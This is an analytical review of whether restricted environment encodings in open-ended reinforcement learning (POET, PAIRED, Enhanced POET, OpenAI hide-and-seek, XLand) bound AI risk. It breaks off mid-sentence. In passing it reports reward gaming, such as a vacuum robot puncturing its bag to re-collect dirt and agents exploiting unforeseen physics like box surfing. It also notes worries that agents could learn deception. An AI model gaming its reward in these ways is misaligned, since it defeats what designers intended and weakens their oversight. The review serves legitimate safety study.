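# Did Restricted Environment Parameterizations Ever Provide a Real Safety Bound?

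## Restricted environment parameterizations and the case that they limit risk

A restricted environment parameterization is a short, fixed list of numbers or symbols from which a computer program builds simulated worlds for training an AI agent. One number might set the height of an obstacle and another the width of a gap. The program can try any combination of values, but it cannot add anything the list leaves out.

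These lists matter for AI safety because some AI systems invent their own training tasks. POET, a system from 2019, could only vary the terrain of an obstacle course, while some newer systems write whole environments as computer code. The older systems may have been safe because of what they could not express, in which case the newer ones lack that protection, but this depends on what exactly the lists limited.

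### Learning from reward, and choosing what to learn from

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes its world, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at most 1, so later rewards usually count for less. The agent isn't told how to earn the reward, so if it is rewarded for reaching a goal square, it has to discover that it must walk around the walls.

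Most of this training happens in simulators. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) gives two reasons. Trial and error takes an enormous number of attempts, and a simulator can supply billions of steps within a few hours. A badly trained robot can also do damage in the real world.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person chooses the task, which consists of the environment and the rules for what earns reward and when an attempt ends. An open-ended system keeps producing new tasks and solutions to them, without a fixed final goal. Jiang and colleagues describe one common arrangement as a game in which a teacher proposes settings of an environment and a student learns to solve them. A good proposal leaves the student room to improve but is not too hard for it to learn.

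Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how much the teacher's incentive matters. In their example, the teacher places the student, a goal and some obstacles on a grid. Random placement seldom produces an interesting maze. A teacher rewarded for the student's failures walls off the goal, and the student learns nothing. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the teacher according to regret, which they estimate as the second agent's score minus the student's. An impossible maze brings no reward because both agents fail it. The teacher does best with mazes that the second agent can solve but the student cannot yet, so it has to find harder ones as the student improves.

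The safety argument rests on the designer's choice of which mazes are possible, since no person chooses which of those mazes the student will see.

### The parameterization as a map

Dennis and colleagues give a formal definition. They add a set Θ of free parameters to a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an environment. They call the result an underspecified process because it describes no particular environment until its parameters have values. A single setting of the parameters is written θ.

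| Part | What it is | In the maze | Does θ affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The actions open to the agent | Its possible moves | No |
| O and I | The observations, and the function that produces them from the state | The limited patch of grid in view | No |
| S | The possible states of the world | Every arrangement of agent, goal and obstacles | No |
| T | The probability of each next state | How the grid changes after a move | Yes, as an extra input |
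| R | The reward for each state | Reward for reaching the goal | No |
| γ | The discount factor | The weight of later reward | No |

In the ordinary model, the transition function T(s′ | s, a) depends on the current state s and the agent's action a. In the underspecified model, it also depends on parameters θ and becomes T(s′ | s, a, θ). The parameters may change at every step, as when θ is a force pushing on a simulated robot, so a complete setting is a sequence of values. Fixing that sequence turns the underspecified environment M into one ordinary environment, M_θ.

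The parameterization maps each permitted value of θ to an environment M_θ. Its image is the set of all environments this map can produce. Dennis and colleagues define the teacher as a function, the "environment policy", that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over parameter sequences. Because the teacher can only choose parameter values, every environment it produces is in the image, however skilled it becomes.

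In this definition, the developer writes T once, and θ is only an input to it. A parameter can add a wall without changing how walls work. A short parameter list therefore shows little about how much can happen under the world's dynamics, which are the fixed rules in T. Minecraft's rules are also fixed, for example, and players have built working computers inside it. The reward rule R is fixed too, but θ places the goal, so the parameters set where the reward is but not what kind of thing earns it.

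The permitted range of each parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. In a second experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the teacher applied twisting forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. The researchers first capped these forces at 0.1 of the agent's own strength, then raised the cap to 1.0 over 300 rounds of training. Once they stopped constraining the teacher, the version rewarded for the agent's failure made the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero. Nothing dangerous happened, but even this short list of parameters allowed tasks that were useless for training.

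Jiang and colleagues use a broader notion of free parameters, which can alter the layout, the objects present, the transition dynamics and even the reward function. Autoverse, a game language for training agents, goes further with the dynamics. *Autoverse* (2024) reports that almost every aspect of them can change during learning.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, do the reverse, holding the dynamics fixed and having a language model write the reward functions as Python programs. The worlds are as simple as any from 2019, and include a card table and a pole balanced on a cart. But the goals an agent can learn to pursue are as varied as the programs a language model can write for that world. Before using each program, Bolouri and colleagues check its syntax and run it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. These checks catch broken programs but do not test whether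 the goal is a good one. Describing a system as "restricted" is therefore incomplete without specifying which part is restricted.

### The safety argument in premises

The case that restricted parameterizations limited risk can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The task generator can pose only tasks that lie in the image of the map.
2. The designer has made sure that no task in the image is harmful.
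3. Agents learn only what the posed tasks teach.
4. Therefore the risk from the system has a limit, and the designer can know that limit before the system runs.

This argument is attractive because, unlike ordinary testing, it covers every task at once. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the safety of an open-ended system as changing over time. They define the risk of a future product as its expected harm, given what an observer has seen so far. A system's products may stay below the acceptable risk threshold for a long time and then exceed it, so a certificate issued today does not cover what the system makes next year.

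A bound over the parameter space would not have this weakness. If the harm from M_θ stays below some level for every θ in Θ, then no run can pose a task whose harm exceeds that level, regardless of the order of the tasks or the length of the run. Here, "safety bound" means a limit on harm that holds for every θ in Θ and that someone can establish in advance.

The first premise is true almost by definition. It fails only if the software has a bug or the generator can act in some way other than supplying parameter values.

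The premise that no task is harmful is much harder for the designer to establish, because a short list of parameters can describe a vast number of tasks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) cites XLand2, a 3D training world with 25 billion task variants. Inspecting each one for a second would take almost 800 years, so the designer has to reason about the family of tasks as a whole. This is easy for some families. For example, no choice of gap width will make an obstacle course teach an agent to write computer viruses.

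The word "harmful" is also hard to apply to a task in a sealed simulation, because the task cannot hurt anyone outside it, even if it consists of knocking down simulated pedestrians. The task becomes dangerous through what the agent learns from it, or through some effect that escapes the simulation. Certifying tasks as harmless therefore already requires a judgment about what the agent will learn, so the argument depends on its third premise more than it first appears to.

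That third premise does not follow from the parameterization, which maps parameters to environments and does not include the agent's policy. Whether an agent learns from a task only what the designer expected depends on the learning method, the network and the dynamics of the world, and only experiments can settle it.

### Four things that a limit could cover

Much of the argument's plausibility comes from conflating four limits: those on the tasks the system presents, on agents' behaviour, on the abilities and goals agents acquire, and on effects outside the simulation. A fixed parameter space directly limits only the tasks.

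An agent's behaviour can surprise the designer even when the task is harmless. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The sets A and S do restrict behaviour, since an agent on a grid can only move around the grid. But those sets belong to the fixed part of the environment, so shortening the parameter list does not shrink them.

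Abilities and goals are even further from the parameters, because they belong to the trained agent and can outlast the environment. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels at which things can go wrong: the ideal objective the experimenter has in mind; the explicit incentives in the algorithm, which may express that objective badly; and the incentives that agents develop if they can themselves learn. Their example is biological evolution, in which the explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans acquired hunger and sexual desire, which once served that end, and then invented birth control. A list of every environment that early humans lived in would not have revealed this outcome. The analogy is loose, since evolution had far more time and variety than any training run, but it shows why tasks and goals have to be limited separately.

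Effects outside the simulation depend on which files, networks and machines the running system can reach, and on what people later do with the trained agent. Neither appears in the formal definition. An agent trained in a one-parameter world on a computer with an open internet connection is less contained than one trained in freely written worlds on an isolated machine. Ecoffet and colleagues thought that many of the near-term risks of open-ended search came from moving agents out of simulation and into the real world, which differs from the model. A narrow parameter space can make that problem worse, because the agent has trained on fewer of the situations it will face.

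### What researchers have said about restriction

The people who built and studied these systems mostly regarded narrow encodings as an obstacle. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued for algorithms that produce general AI by generating their own learning environments. He had helped create POET, but saw a drawback in that it could produce only the challenges its parameters allowed. He wanted an encoding that could express any possible learning environment. Jiang and colleagues made the same complaint about parameterized simulators in general, arguing that the agent's learning "will eventually plateau". They proposed searching through environments written as programs.

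Hughes and colleagues apply this diagnosis to particular systems. They argue that POET must run out of novelty once its agents can handle every terrain it can generate. For AdA, the agent trained in XLand2, new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. *Autoverse* similarly says that learning in the field's earlier environments generally stopped at a rather low level of capability.

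The best version of the safety argument builds on this complaint. If a narrow task space stops agents from becoming very capable, it also limits what they can do wrong, without anyone having to inspect each task. The early systems' apparent harmlessness is consistent with this argument.

AdA's plateau is weaker than a safety bound, though, because researchers discovered it by running the system rather than establishing it beforehand. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to both the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, and they report that increasing either one let the agent handle a wider range of environments. The same parameter space can therefore have a higher ceiling for a larger agent, so a designer who relied on the plateau would be relying partly on the limited size of that year's networks.

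Clune did see reasons to limit expressiveness. He suggested that researchers might confine all environments to a simulator based on real physics, which would make the search more tractable and the resulting skills more relevant to our world and easier for people to understand. He offered comprehensibility as a way to make the research work, though it may sound like a safety benefit. Later in the essay, he discussed the dangers of a runaway process that might succeed suddenly, less control than when people build an AI piece by piece, and values unlike our own. He worried in particular that agents raised in ruthless competition might acquire deception and violence because these help them win. Since that worry is about what an environment rewards, a narrow encoding would not relieve it if the environments still rewarded ruthlessness. Clune called for dedicated safety research but did not list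 the choice of encoding among the precautions.

Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They saw reason for doubt because such a search involves chance, feedback between agents and environments, and long chains of indirect effects, so its products may be hard to predict from its starting conditions. They also allowed that there might be higher-level regularities a designer could learn to use. They wanted researchers to study, among other questions, how changes in a system's incentives or encoding affect what it discovers. They treated the encoding as a possible means of control that should be tested in low-stakes systems, and they said they had few confident recommendations.

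Some of the same researchers saw a safety benefit in a broader range of environments. Dennis and colleagues observe that many risks come from systems acting unexpectedly in situations their designers had not considered. They hope that automatic environment design could generate such situations during training and reveal the unexpected behavior before deployment. On this view, each task that the parameterization rules out is also a test that the agent never takes. The two positions are compatible, since a designer might want few dangerous lessons and many hard tests, but a cap on the number of parameters restricts tasks without distinguishing between the two.

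The tone had become more urgent by the time language models were powering open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading systems "operate in narrow, simulated environments", and warned that understanding the dangers would become critical as training moved into broader simulations or the real world. They came close to saying that narrowness had limited the danger. But their phrase combines two protections. "Narrow" describes the tasks and "simulated" describes the containment, and a system can lose either one while keeping the other.

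Sheth and colleagues argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, because unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They propose various constraints and forms of oversight but reject broad constraints on development. They want developers to state explicitly how they balance creativity and control, with tighter limits where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

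None of these authors defends a restricted environment encoding as a safety measure in its own right. Such a defence may exist elsewhere, but the premise-by-premise argument is best understood as a reconstruction made in hindsight, after newer systems had dropped the restriction. The designers of these encodings restricted them because they wanted something they could build, search and measure.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) begins with a related idea, which is to train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). This approach seeks safety through the content of the environment, regardless of the format used to specify it.

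The closest thing to an explicit defence of restriction comes from work on AI systems that rewrite their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, describes a coding agent that repeatedly modifies itself and keeps an archive of the results. It lists confining the process to coding benchmarks and the agent's own Python code as a safeguard, along with sandboxing, time limits and human monitoring. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a similar position on a related system. Its experiments ran in isolated containers without network access, and its agents had no means of acting outside software work. It calls for a safety review before anyone gives such agents a broader range of actions.

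In both cases the narrow scope is one layer among several, and isolation provides much of the protection. The results also show that a narrow set of tasks may do little to limit what an agent can do. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, the best agent developed on one coding benchmark scored 28.9% on a second benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

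## What a short list of parameters rules out: obstacle courses and mazes

The case for a safety bound is strongest for POET, because anyone who reads its code can work out what every possible task will look like before the program runs. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Every course is a strip of two-dimensional ground, and eight numbers describe its obstacles.

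### The numbers POET could change

| Setting | Starting value | Size of one mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | Random, 0 to 0.6 | Random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Stump height, gap width and step height each take two numbers, a minimum and a maximum. The simulator draws the size of each obstacle from that range, so one course can have both narrow and wide gaps. POET also stores a random seed with each course so it can rebuild exactly the same terrain.

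Everything else stays the same from course to course. The walker has a hull and two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. Its controller is a neural network that receives 24 numbers: ten distance readings from rangefinders, and 14 measurements of the body's own position and movement. It outputs four numbers, one for each motor. The reward at each step is

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque),

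or −100 if the walker falls. An attempt ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or runs out of time after 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the walker reached the end with a total score of at least 230.

Whatever values POET picks, the task is to cross a strip of ground, and the reward is for moving forward upright without wasting effort. A designer can know this without inspecting each course, because the reward formula contains none of the eight numbers.

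The controller's design also supports the premise that agents learn only what the tasks teach. The network has about 2,800 adjustable weights and no memory, so its output depends only on the current readings. It has no input through which it could receive a message, and its only output is torque at four joints. It might still learn a strange way to walk, particularly if the simulator has a fault it can exploit.

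### How POET makes courses and trains walkers

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained controller. It then repeatedly adds courses, trains the controller paired with each one, and tries controllers on one another's courses.

POET can make new courses from an existing one once that course's own walker scores at least 200. It copies the course, raises or lowers some or all of its settings by one mutation step, and picks a new seed, making up to 512 candidates in a round. Each candidate inherits a copy of its parent's controller. POET discards candidates on which that controller scores below 50, because they are too hard to learn from yet, or above 300, because they are too easy. It ranks the rest by how far their settings lie from those of earlier courses and gives priority to the most unusual. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest courses.

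These checks measure difficulty and novelty. They don't test whether crossing the course is a good thing to learn, and they don't need to as long as every course has the same harmless reward.

POET trains each controller with evolution strategies, a method that makes 512 slightly altered copies of the controller, scores each one, and shifts the controller's weights towards the copies that did well. POET also periodically tests each controller on the other courses, both unchanged and after one step of training there. If a controller from another course beats the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one.

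One of these transfers shows how indirect the learning can be. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept stumbling on them until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker transferred back to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. The upright walker eventually scored 349, while the shuffler reached 309 with the same amount of training and no transfer. Wang, Stanley and colleagues (2019) conclude in *POET*, a shorter account for general readers, that learning a harder task can produce a better solution to a simpler one.

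### How skilled the walkers became

Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, each run taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. They rated a course's difficulty by how many of three thresholds it met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard benchmark from which they adapted the simulator. POET created and solved courses that met all three thresholds, taking an average of 2,178 iterations per course. In each run, it made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's controller with one transferred from another course, and about half succeeded. When the researchers ran POET three more times without transfer, it solved no courses that met all three thresholds.

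Ordinary training could not match these results. The researchers trained new walkers directly on five of POET's courses, five times per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. Many walkers moved forward a little and then froze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. The researchers also tried a hand-designed curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty towards a chosen course. It often worked for the easiest group of courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

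The eight numbers therefore did not prevent the walkers from becoming skilled. Within its domain, POET found abilities that the researchers could not produce by more direct methods. A designer could still rule out in advance any ability unrelated to getting a two-legged body across the ground.

The difficulty of the courses was also limited. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the system could eventually "max out" the permitted gap widths and stump heights, and that the walker's fixed body limits how wide a gap it can jump. A course can therefore lie inside the parameter space but never enter the population, because no walker can score 50 on it.

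### What kept chess out

Clune noted that the obstacle-course simulator could not create challenges involving doors, tire swings, swimming, chess or different types of mathematics. It could not produce sounds or smells either. He meant the list as a criticism of the encoding, but for the safety argument it shows what the designer could exclude with certainty.

The short parameter list explains little of why the environment has no doors, swimming or chess. A door needs a movable object, which the terrain does not include. Swimming needs water and therefore new dynamics. Chess needs pieces, rules, a way to choose a move and a reward for winning. Adding more parameters to the existing eight would not supply any of these unless a programmer first wrote the code for them to control.

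If a programmer wrote a chess game and connected it to the parameter list, one extra parameter would be enough to switch it on. A designer who wants to know what the list excludes therefore has to read the code as well as count the parameters.

### Counting mazes

The size of the parameter space can be calculated for the maze generator of Dennis and colleagues. Its grid is 15 by 15 tiles, with a wall around the edge that leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. The generator picks one of these tiles 52 times. The first pick places the agent, the second places the goal and the other 50 place walls. Picking an occupied tile for a wall has no effect, so a maze can have from 0 to 50 walls.

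There are 169 possible tiles for the agent, then 168 for the goal, which leaves 167 where walls can go. If C(167, k) is the number of ways to choose k of those tiles, the number of different mazes is

169 × 168 × [C(167, 0) + C(167, 1) + … + C(167, 50)] ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷.

This count leaves out the agent's starting direction. The number of possible parameter lists is 169⁵², or about 7 × 10¹¹⁵, which is larger than the number of mazes because placing the same walls in a different order gives the same maze.

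Every maze sets the agent the same kind of task, in which it earns its reward by finding a way around the walls to the goal. This is true even when the walls seal off the goal and make the task impossible. No arrangement of walls creates an opponent, a conversation or a second goal. The designer can establish this from the rules of the grid, without checking every maze, which would take a computer about 2 × 10³¹ years at a billion mazes per second.

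A generator could have a single switch that selects either one fixed maze or a game of chess. Its parameter space would have only two points, but they would differ more in what an agent must do than any two of the 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes do. The size of a parameter space is therefore a poor guide to how varied its environments are or whether any of them is dangerous.

The number of possible mazes is also a poor guide to how much agents will learn. Dennis and colleagues tried a second encoding, in which the generator went through the 169 tiles in order and put the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. This removed the cap of 50 walls and, by the same reckoning, allows about 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes, nearly nine million times as many as before. Training went much worse, with an average solved path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the first encoding. The researchers suspected that an untrained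 generator was more likely to produce impossible mazes with this encoding, and agents could learn nothing from those.

Results also depend on how the generator searches the space. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares several methods on mazes with between 0 and 60 walls. On one test maze, agents trained with PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, succeeded 1% of the time, while agents trained with ACCEL, which makes small changes to earlier mazes, succeeded 79% of the time. In another experiment, PAIRED could place up to 25 walls but placed fewer and fewer until its mazes were almost empty. A bound that covers every point in the space holds for all these methods, but it doesn't indicate whether the resulting agent will be capable or nearly useless.

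### Removing the limit on purpose

Wang, Lehman and colleagues, who created POET, soon set out to remove its restriction so that the system could keep producing new courses for longer. Their *Enhanced POET* (2020) replaced the hand-picked settings with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that draws the terrain. The network takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there, so running it for every x along the course produces a complete landscape.

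Each CPPN starts with no hidden nodes and usually produces flat or sloping ground. Mutations adjust its weights and can add nodes and connections, so the description of a course no longer has a fixed length. In theory, a large enough CPPN can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

This created a problem for POET's search for novelty. The original system measured how different two courses were by comparing their settings directly. That made sense when each setting stood for something like gap width, but the weights of a CPPN have no such direct meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each course two separate descriptions, an encoding that the program uses to build the course and a characterization that it uses to compare the course with others.

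Their new characterization ignores the shape of the ground and records how well different walkers do on it. They call it PATA-EC, for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization". The calculation has four steps:

1. Run every current and archived agent on the course and record the scores.
2. Clip very low and very high scores, since outright failure and easy success reveal little about what an agent could still learn.
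3. Replace the scores with ranks, and rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the difference between two courses as the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, which gives them values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. C comes last because it walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps and the order changes to C, A, B. The values for A, B and C are now 0, −0.5 and 0.5, so the distance between the two courses is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A third course that again produced the order A, B, C would be at distance zero from the flat one, even if its ground looked quite different.

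PATA-EC works without any knowledge of what the environments contain, so researchers could use it in almost any domain. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a harmless new challenge from a harmful one. It also removes a step from the original POET, in which a person had to write down the features that could vary between courses and so at least had a chance to think about them.

Wang and colleagues also needed to measure whether the system was still producing new kinds of courses. They proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far in the run, and the system eventually solves it.

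They compared the two systems over five runs each. The original POET's total, with the old encoding, levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's total was still climbing at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attributed the slowdown to the courses getting harder and taking longer to solve.

This comparison changed the algorithm and the encoding together, so it cannot show that the encoding caused the plateau. A separate experiment makes it more likely that it did. When the researchers used PATA-EC, the better novelty measure, with the old hand-picked settings, they got the same diversity and difficulty as before but used about 82% more computation. The new measure did not help much while the courses could vary in only a few ways.

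The old list of settings limited POET's supply of new obstacle courses. Without it, walkers learned to cross ground as irregular as a dried lava flow and to brace for landing after a long fall. They still did not learn to open doors or play chess, because the body, the reward and the rest of the simulator had not changed.

The walkers' skills also remained narrow. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on the first 80 courses that run had created and solved, and no agent could handle most of them. They expected even the enhanced system to eventually stop producing anything new, because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes.

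Enhanced POET comes close to a direct test of whether the short list kept the system safe. It replaced the list with a description that could grow without limit. If the list had been preventing harm, removing it should have allowed some new kind of task, but the tasks still only involved walking.

The researchers' ambitions did conflict with a safety bound in another way. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in an accompanying article also titled *Enhanced POET*, looked forward to "a domain without bounds, or at least with bounds beyond our understanding", which no designer could vouch for in advance. CPPN terrain does not go that far, because the network outputs only the height of the ground.

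### Keeping the numbers and changing something else

The opposite test is a thought experiment: keep POET's eight numbers exactly as they were, and change another part of the system.

Suppose a programmer rewards the walker for how hard it hits the stumps, but leaves the table of settings and their ranges the same. POET still mutates its courses and keeps those of middling difficulty, but it now produces controllers that are good at kicking. Nobody gets hurt inside the simulation, but the designer could no longer claim that every task in the space teaches something harmless.

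Wang and colleagues' plans included giving each environment its own reward function, which they called "a natural extension" of POET. They suggested that the system could encode and optimize rewards in the same way as the rest of the environment, and thought that a truly open-ended process would ultimately need rewards that change.

The POET paper also suggested using the algorithm in other domains, including the search for new chemical processes. A few numbers might then set the temperature, the pressure and the proportions of the ingredients, in a list as short as the one for obstacle courses. But if the search rewarded toxicity, it could lead to a recipe that someone might follow outside the computer.

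Suppose a three-dimensional version of POET's controller, trained in the same way and with the same reward, ran a real robot in a corridor with people. (POET's own controllers would probably fall over, since they learned to balance in two dimensions.) The robot's rangefinders would measure only distances, so a small child standing in the way could produce much the same readings as a stump, and the controller has learned to step or jump over stumps. The reward had no penalty for touching anyone.

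The short list offers no protection here. It also excluded people from every training course, so the controller was never trained to avoid them.

The maze agents raise a similar problem. An agent that can get past unfamiliar walls to a goal has learned the same skill whether the goal later stands for a charging station or a human target, and none of the 52 choices that define a maze specifies which. Dennis and colleagues named better automated weapons among the possible harms of their approach. They added that the more complex behaviour it produces could increase the effects by allowing people to use robots more widely.

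Simulation was also meant to be temporary. Clune imagined that a general AI raised in virtual worlds could move into a robot and learn to get around in our world, "including helping and otherwise interacting with humans". He expected it to adapt by itself because it would learn quickly from little data. POET's walkers are far from that kind of agent, and their successful moves between courses provide no evidence that they could cope with people.

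Most of what prevented harm, then, was outside the parameter list. The reward was for walking, the controller could only move four joints, and nobody gave it a real body. The designers built the first two limits into the fixed code, while the third depended on what people did after training.

The restriction did provide some protection, because POET's generator could change only the obstacle settings. It could not change the reward, redesign the body or add new objects. Enhanced POET replaced the short list of parameters with a CPPN but kept this protection, since a CPPN can alter only the ground. The protection came from limiting which parts of the environment the generator could change, not from limiting the number of parameters.

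## How unplanned tasks appear inside a bounded parameter space

Limiting what a generator can change limits an agent's tasks only if all of those tasks come from the generator. This was true of POET, where each walker had a course to itself. When two agents share a world, each also has to deal with what the other does. This creates emergent tasks, which are tasks that no parameter describes.

### Why the other players belong in the definition of a task

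*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) extends the formal model of a parameterized environment to n agents. The next state depends on every agent's action, so the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, θ). Agent 1's expected reward depends on θ, its own policy π₁ and the policies of all the other agents.

Suppose there are two agents, and agent 2's policy π₂ stays fixed for a while. Averaging over the actions that agent 2 might take gives the world as agent 1 meets it:

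T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, θ), summed over every possible a₂.

This simple version assumes that agent 2 sees the whole state and needs no memory. T₁ is the transition function of an ordinary single-agent environment in which agent 2's behavior is part of the dynamics. But T₁ depends on both θ and π₂, and the designer has limited only θ. Even if θ never changes, agent 1 can face a new environment whenever agent 2 learns something.

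Each task therefore corresponds to a pair (θ, π₂). The parameter list covers θ, which may be a few numbers, but not π₂, which is a neural network with 1.6 million adjustable weights in the hide-and-seek experiment described below.

Samvelyan and colleagues give an invented example with four environments and three opponents. They score each pairing by regret, which is how far the student falls short of the best possible result. In the first environment, the regret is 0.6 against opponent A, 0.1 against B and 0.2 against C. The average of 0.3 ties for the lowest of the four environments, so a designer who judged environments by their averages would rank this one among the least demanding, even though 0.6 is the highest regret of all twelve pairings.

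Their training method searches for difficult pairs of environments and opponents, not just difficult environments. They prove that if training reaches equilibrium in a game where everyone sees the full state, the student plays an equilibrium strategy in every environment against every rational opponent. Like a safety bound, this guarantee covers the whole parameter space, but it concerns how well the student plays, not whether its play does harm.

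### How agents set problems for each other

Researchers call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. Nobody specifies the problems or chooses their order. When one side finds a winning strategy, the other side's old policy receives less reward, so training favours whatever counters the new strategy. Once a counter appears, the first side has a new problem.

The usual way to produce an autocurriculum is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as skilled as it is. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes that self-play can cycle because agents may forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. An autocurriculum can therefore keep producing new problems without steadily improving the agents.

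*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, which was created at OpenAI. In it, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The program randomized the walls and rooms, the shapes of the boxes, and where everything started. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

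Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Approximate games played by then |
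|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers pursue them | Early training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers bring a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
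| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last phase, so box surfing and the defence against it surprised them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

Box surfing depended on two ordinary rules. An agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and an agent that grabbed a box moved together with it. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. Both rules are part of the fixed dynamics, so even the complete list of randomized settings gives no sign that boxes could serve as vehicles.

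### Whether narrower settings prevent surprises

The same experiment offers some support for restriction, because fewer phases emerged in a narrower set of environments. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four phases appeared, or two if each team had a single agent. The single-agent teams again went through only two phases when the boxes and starting positions were also fixed.

However, all six phases still appeared when the environment was restricted to one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls and starting positions remained random. The researchers learned which settings mattered by training the agents repeatedly, but a safety bound has to be available before training starts.

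Computing power also affected which strategies appeared. In one set of tests, agents trained with the standard batches of 64,000 chunks of experience learned ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, they did not learn it within the number of games allowed. A team that tried the environment on a smaller computer might have concluded that it produced only the early strategies, even though the parameter space was the same.

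In a variant of the game with a different objective, seekers earned points by collecting 50 pieces of food, and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which Baker and colleagues called "completely surprising to us".

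The hide-and-seek environment already penalized hiders who went too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the penalty was extended to the whole game, the hiders still learned to push the seekers into the corner, by staying near the middle and using a long box. Learning this took about twice as much training as before.

Baker and colleagues wrote that the strategy space of hide-and-seek was "inherently bounded" and would probably not go beyond the six phases. This is a limit on strategies rather than on parameters, and they stated it after watching hundreds of millions of games and having already been wrong once about which phase would be last.

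### Large numbers of games from a small vocabulary

Hide-and-seek had one fixed objective. DeepMind's XLand varied the objectives as well, but built them all from a small vocabulary. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes a 3D world with ramps, floors at different heights, and movable objects in four shapes and three colours. It defines a task as a world, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies, which a parameter list leaves out.

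The goals use four physical relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it. Each relation can apply to objects, players or floors, and each has a negative form. Applying them to everything in the world gives about 200 basic statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal joins these statements with "and" and "or". For example, it might be:

(hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere) or (see the opponent)

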